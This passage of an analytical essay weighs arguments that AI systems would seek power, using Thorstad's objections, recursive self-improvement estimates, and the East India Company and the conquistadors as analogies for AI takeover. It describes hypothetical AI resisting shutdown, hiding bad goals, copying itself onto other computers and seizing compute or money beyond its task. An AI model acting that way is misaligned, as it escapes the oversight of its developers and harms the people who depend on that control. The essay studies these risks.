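This is fairly weak evidence. A model can give the right answer in a conversation but act differently when it has a task and the tools to carry it out. Thorstad himself notes that an AI with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them.

The most basic of his three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it concerns shutdown. An AI that was already trying to take over might resist being switched off, but this does not show that an AI would try to take over in the first place. He also objects that their definition of power is very broad. By that definition, an AI that put itself in the best position to save the whales would be seeking power.

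Thorstad draws here on another sceptic, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that rational agents with randomly selected desires have some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. By Thorstad's account, Gallow also finds that such agents may favour keeping their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

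Thorstad's next objection is that counting outcomes gives strange results. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers can easily make AI safe by adding a Dreamland, or the number of states is not a good guide to what an AI would do.

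Suppose the first door now offers a choice among nine slightly different versions of A, and the second still offers B, C and D. If we draw all twelve values independently, the best outcome is behind the first door three times in four. But an AI that cared little about A would probably care little about any of the nine versions, so their values shouldn't be drawn independently. This seriously weakens the argument about shutdown. It seems to weaken the argument about resources less, because an AI could use the same computers for very different things, such as curing a disease or designing a paperclip factory.

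Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffling an agent's values tells us little about which values it is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, but their number does not make it more likely that he could have grown up to prefer one of them. Training, too, makes some goals much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

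Tarsney had already replied in 2025 to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agreed that the existing theorems assumed too much about agents' goals and situations, and offered his own results as more general support. His results support the claim that agents with random goals would often choose more power, but they do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Tarsney does not claim that they do. He offers no argument that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random, though he thinks even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

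Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about training. Thorstad's comparison with a bank robbery works if training gives an AI values that outweigh what it could gain from power. The hardest test of those values would come if the AI could take near-absolute power, because it would then have the most to gain and people might have no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

### What real systems have done

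Thorstad describes some simple experiments from 2022 that look like cases of accumulation. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept cutting them down as fast as it could in new environments, causing deforestation.

Neither experiment is good evidence for instrumental convergence. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have gone on to open them. This one had apparently learned during training to pursue keys as a final goal rather than a means. That could also lead an AI to accumulate resources, but for a different reason from the one Omohundro and Bostrom gave. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and notes that many of the known examples come from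 very simple systems.

An AI might also take something it was not supposed to have just to complete a single task. Bostrom expects many kinds of agents to want information, for example, but if an AI broke rules to get information it needed for one task, that alone would not show that it wanted information for anything else.

An AI would be accumulating resources open-endedly if it gathered money, computing power or access for whatever it might do next, or kept gathering them after its task was over. Even then, if every system had the same task, this behavior would be weak evidence about whether agents with different final goals would seek the same resources.

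Researchers could test this by giving agents unrelated tasks and the same opportunity to take spare computing power, even though taking it would put them at some disadvantage. If only the agents with heavy calculations to do took it, and they stopped when they had enough, they would be using it as an ordinary means to an end. If agents with very different tasks all took more than they needed and held on to it, that would be much better evidence for instrumental convergence.

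## How far does the Company's expansion resemble the argument about AI?

Instrumental convergence is easy to confuse with a feedback loop. Instrumental convergence is the claim that an agent would probably want resources as a means to its final goals, whatever those goals are. A feedback loop exists whenever having some resources helps to bring in more, even if nobody is aiming at growth. Savings, for example, earn interest whether or not their owner wants to be rich. An agent can also take resources for good reasons and never gain any more from them.

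### Different aims, one treasury

The people who ran the Company had various aims, including dividends, prize money and military security, and Bengal's land tax helped with nearly all of them. Adam Smith thought that even the Company as a single body had two conflicting interests. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on AI-generated propaganda, quotes his argument in *The Wealth of Nations* that merchants who became sovereigns shared the interest of the country they governed, but that their interest as merchants was "directly opposite". Tax revenue could serve either interest, because it could pay for courts or for cargoes.

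But people who found revenue useful did not always try to get more of it. The directors welcomed the Awadh cession of 1801, yet in 1823 they sent Lord Amherst to India with orders to avoid taking territory. They are a good example of the gap Thorstad sees between finding a means useful and pursuing it, though they seem to have worried more about expense than morality.

The Company could keep expanding even when many of the people responsible for it would have preferred to stop, because a governor-general could start a war months before they heard of it. Similarly, even if nine out of ten AI systems declined to gather power, the tenth might still cause trouble if it had the means.

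The Company is a small and biased sample for testing instrumental convergence, though. Tarsney considers agents with random goals, but the Company's shareholders, officers and ministers were far from randomly selected. They were all human, most came from the same country, and many drew an income from the same treasury.

Indian rulers are slightly better evidence. Tipu Sultan and the Peshwa also sought revenue to pay soldiers, though their aims differed from the Company's. But they had armed neighbours, and a ruler who neglected his army might soon have lost his state. Their behaviour may tell us more about competition than about what any agent with a goal would do.

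### Did the Company's growth feed itself?

The Company borrowed heavily, and salt and opium supplied much of its best surplus. A popular version of the loop, given by the American news site Talking Points Memo, therefore overstates the role of land revenue when it claims that Bengal's tax base could fund all the later conquests. Conquests strengthened the loop only when they brought in more money than they cost, as the Awadh cession probably did and the first Burma war did not.

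Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a stricter test to AI. They ask whether progress would speed up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power used to train models, stopped growing. If the growth rate falls as the technology improves, progress fizzles out. If it stays constant, growth is exponential. They call it self-sustaining acceleration only if the growth rate rises.

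Roy's estimates of British revenue in India allow a rough comparison with the argument about AI. Revenue grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1764 to 1800, 2.7 per cent from 1800 to 1818, and 1.4 per cent from 1818 to 1853. Over these long periods the growth rate did not rise, and it eventually fell. Even these rates overstate how much growth came from land revenue and armies feeding each other, because rising opium sales and cheaper credit also helped the Company.

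Revenue grew faster than average under Richard Wellesley, rising about 7 per cent a year between 1798 and 1806, according to figures given to Parliament. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar "growth spurts" in AI, because some parts of a system are easier to improve than others but may soon reach a limit. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, researchers can at most double its speed. The Company's spurt had a comparable limit, because it took much of the rich land of the Ganges plain early and later conquered a good deal of poorer country.

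### The AI research loop

Cunningham and colleagues are most interested in the research loop, in which better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and those make the next AI more capable. They measure algorithms by their efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard.

They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. To find the strength of the whole loop they multiply the links together:

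return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

The first term is about 1. By the estimates the paper uses, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and research effort (staff and computing power for experiments) has roughly tripled too. Research effort therefore has to triple each time efficiency triples to keep the same pace.

The third term is about 6.5 and comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. AI could sustain the pace without outside help only if those 7 points tripled research effort, or roughly 15 per cent more effort for every point.

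The middle term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

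At 9 per cent a point, tripling algorithmic efficiency would multiply research effort by about 1.9, but research effort needs to triple. The product of the three terms is roughly 0.6. The paper therefore concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated their gains, which would make the loop weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and a point now seems to be worth more than at the start. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The same month, two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation where they work, that the calibration was "very loose"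 and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Eth and Davidson (2025) are more confident that the loop could become strong enough. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* says the loop was weak because people were still doing nearly all the thinking. It adds that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which flattens as the system nears some physical limit.

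*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a model in which progress can be rapid without a feedback loop driving it, and a loop can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. In the same model, organisations that share their improvements can form a loop together even when none of them could do so alone. The Company's presidencies offer a loose parallel, since Bombay could not have paid for its own army without money from Bengal.

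### An AI firm and an AI system

The closest modern parallel to the Company's loop is the growth of an AI firm. Better models bring in revenue, which the firm spends on computer chips and data to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

AI firms' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still finance most of their spending. The Company also spent money before it had earned it. It owed its bondholders interest whether or not a war succeeded, whereas a firm that sells shares owes its shareholders no fixed payment. An AI firm that borrowed to build data centres would be more like the Company, because it would need revenue to pay the interest. It is unclear how strongly better models and investment feed each other. Cunningham and colleagues list credible estimates of how a firm's financing costs respond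 when its models improve among the data they would most like to see.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes corporate advantages in data and computing power as "uniquely self-reinforcing" with AI. "Uniquely" is too strong, because Bengal's taxes helped pay for armies that conquered more land for the Company to tax. The claim is also about firms, and a firm can grow very large using AI that has no goals of its own, just as the Company grew using revenue from Bengal's farmland.

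An AI system would be accumulating resources for itself only if it gained some control over them. For example, it might copy itself onto other computers, obtain money it could spend, or persuade its developer to give it more computing power than its work required. The Company's servants are a better analogy for this than the Company itself, because the people working inside an organisation can prosper separately from it. Many of the servants made fortunes from presents in the years before the Company ran out of money.

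The firm's growth still matters to the argument about AI systems, because it puts more computing power within reach of the systems it trains and probably gives them more access to the outside world. If those systems did seek resources, there would be more for them to take.

### Conquest as a precedent

Several writers have compared AI or technology firms with the Company, and most are worried about the firms. The political scientist Allison Stanger calls the leading AI laboratories "the AI Raj". She also compares the Company's gradual colonisation of India with the rapid spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, through American public life, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), where she is an associate. In a passage reposted by (Roughly) Daily, she argues that the Company's commercial success gradually justified new powers, and that each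 gain in efficiency now justifies new powers for AI firms.

Her comparison fits the Diwani reasonably well, since a weak government handed a public function to a private firm, but it fits the later wars much less well.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), which discusses AI companies and mathematicians, quotes Stanger but draws a different lesson, "not conquest but treaty". The Company's history offers little reassurance about treaties. Saadat Ali of Awadh lost more than half his revenue through one while the Company's regiments were already in his country.

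In an essay that DT Next reprinted, the historian William Dalrymple argues that technology firms are acquiring the powers of states, though he admits that they have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. His main example is Elon Musk's decision in 2022 not to provide Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Dalrymple likens this to the Company's directors deciding in London whether to fight an Indian ruler. But the directors often learned of a war after it had begun, so a governor-general would be a closer comparison. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) also concedes that technology firms may lack the Company's economic and military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

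*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses conquest to argue about AI systems themselves. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had taken the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro set out against the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies who had more cannon. Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only moderately better technology and strategy, so an AI might do it too. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

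Some readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was a major cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

Kokotajlo can point out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. However, Afonso was trying to hold ports and did not conquer an empire, so none of Kokotajlo's cases shows an empire being conquered without an epidemic. The Company did conquer a large territory without the help of an epidemic, which helps his argument. But it did so while the Mughal Empire was breaking up, which supports the caveat he withdrew.

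Kokotajlo's argument also doesn't depend on either of the claims at the start of this section. It is about whether a small force could win, whatever its motives and even if its first gains did little to help it later. Cortés's early victories did help him later by bringing him allies, and he made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. But he finished within about two years, while the Company took most of a century and had to fund itself from its conquests as it expanded.

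### Who could refuse?

None of these authors sets the cases side by side as the following table does, and its last column is partly guesswork.

| | The Company | An AI firm | An AI system acting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gathers | Taxable land and troops | Revenue, chips and data | Computing power, money or access |
| Who decides to expand | Governors-general, sometimes ministers | Managers and investors | The system, if it has goals that lead it to |
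| What pays for growth at first | Loans backed by land tax | Mostly outside investment | Whatever it can earn or take |
| Who can refuse | Sepoys, lenders, landholders | Investors, staff, customers, local residents | People who control the computers, if they notice |
| Who can stop it | Parliament | Governments and courts | Its developer or a government, if they still can |

The Company depended on people who could refuse its orders, as many of its sepoys did in 1824 and 1857. An AI might run many copies of itself that needed no wages and had no separate interests, and it would then be free of one of the strongest checks that the Company faced. But it would still need electricity, chips and somebody to maintain them. Kokotajlo himself imagines a takeover in which people follow AI advisers and suppress those who don't. An AI that ruled this way would depend on human obedience, much as the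 Company did.

Lenders could also refuse, and those who lent to the Company could judge its prospects from a tax system that had existed for centuries. The Company rarely had to create a tax system in the places it took. An AI would also find working systems to use, such as banks and rented servers. But the owner of a server can usually cancel an account, while Saadat Ali had no comparable way to remove the Company's regiments.

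Finally, Parliament could change the Company's constitution, and in 1858 it took away the Company's territories. Dalrymple concludes hopefully that states can master corporations, though he notes how long it took in this case. AI firms already face local opposition. According to Cunningham and colleagues, protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A firm has to obey such decisions or fight them in court, but an AI system running on computers that nobody knew about would be harder to regulate.

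### The conquests that failed

People seldom choose failed companies as precedents. The East India Company gets attention because it ended up ruling India, and this makes its methods look more reliable than they were. Someone who studied it in 1690, just after the Mughals defeated it, would have concluded that its methods were unreliable. The Dutch East India Company carried about 72 per cent of the seaborne trade around the Cape of Good Hope in the 1710s, by Dalrymple's figure, but was bankrupt by the end of the century.

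Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three great conquests by men from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. He also says he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. From Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a similar story from about the same time, and found one. This supports his case, but he was looking for another success. A better test would have been to search for expeditions with similar ambitions, whether or not they succeeded.

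Eighteenth-century India offers a rough version of that test. The Marathas, Mysore, Awadh, Hyderabad and the nawabs of Bengal all taxed farmers to pay soldiers, and some of them grew quickly for a time, but only the Company kept growing. One in six is not a true success rate, because the Company defeated or restrained several of the others, and they could not all have ruled the same land. Still, it suggests that revenue and an army were poor predictors of continued expansion. A fair sample for AI would likewise have to include the systems that had a chance to gather resources and did not.
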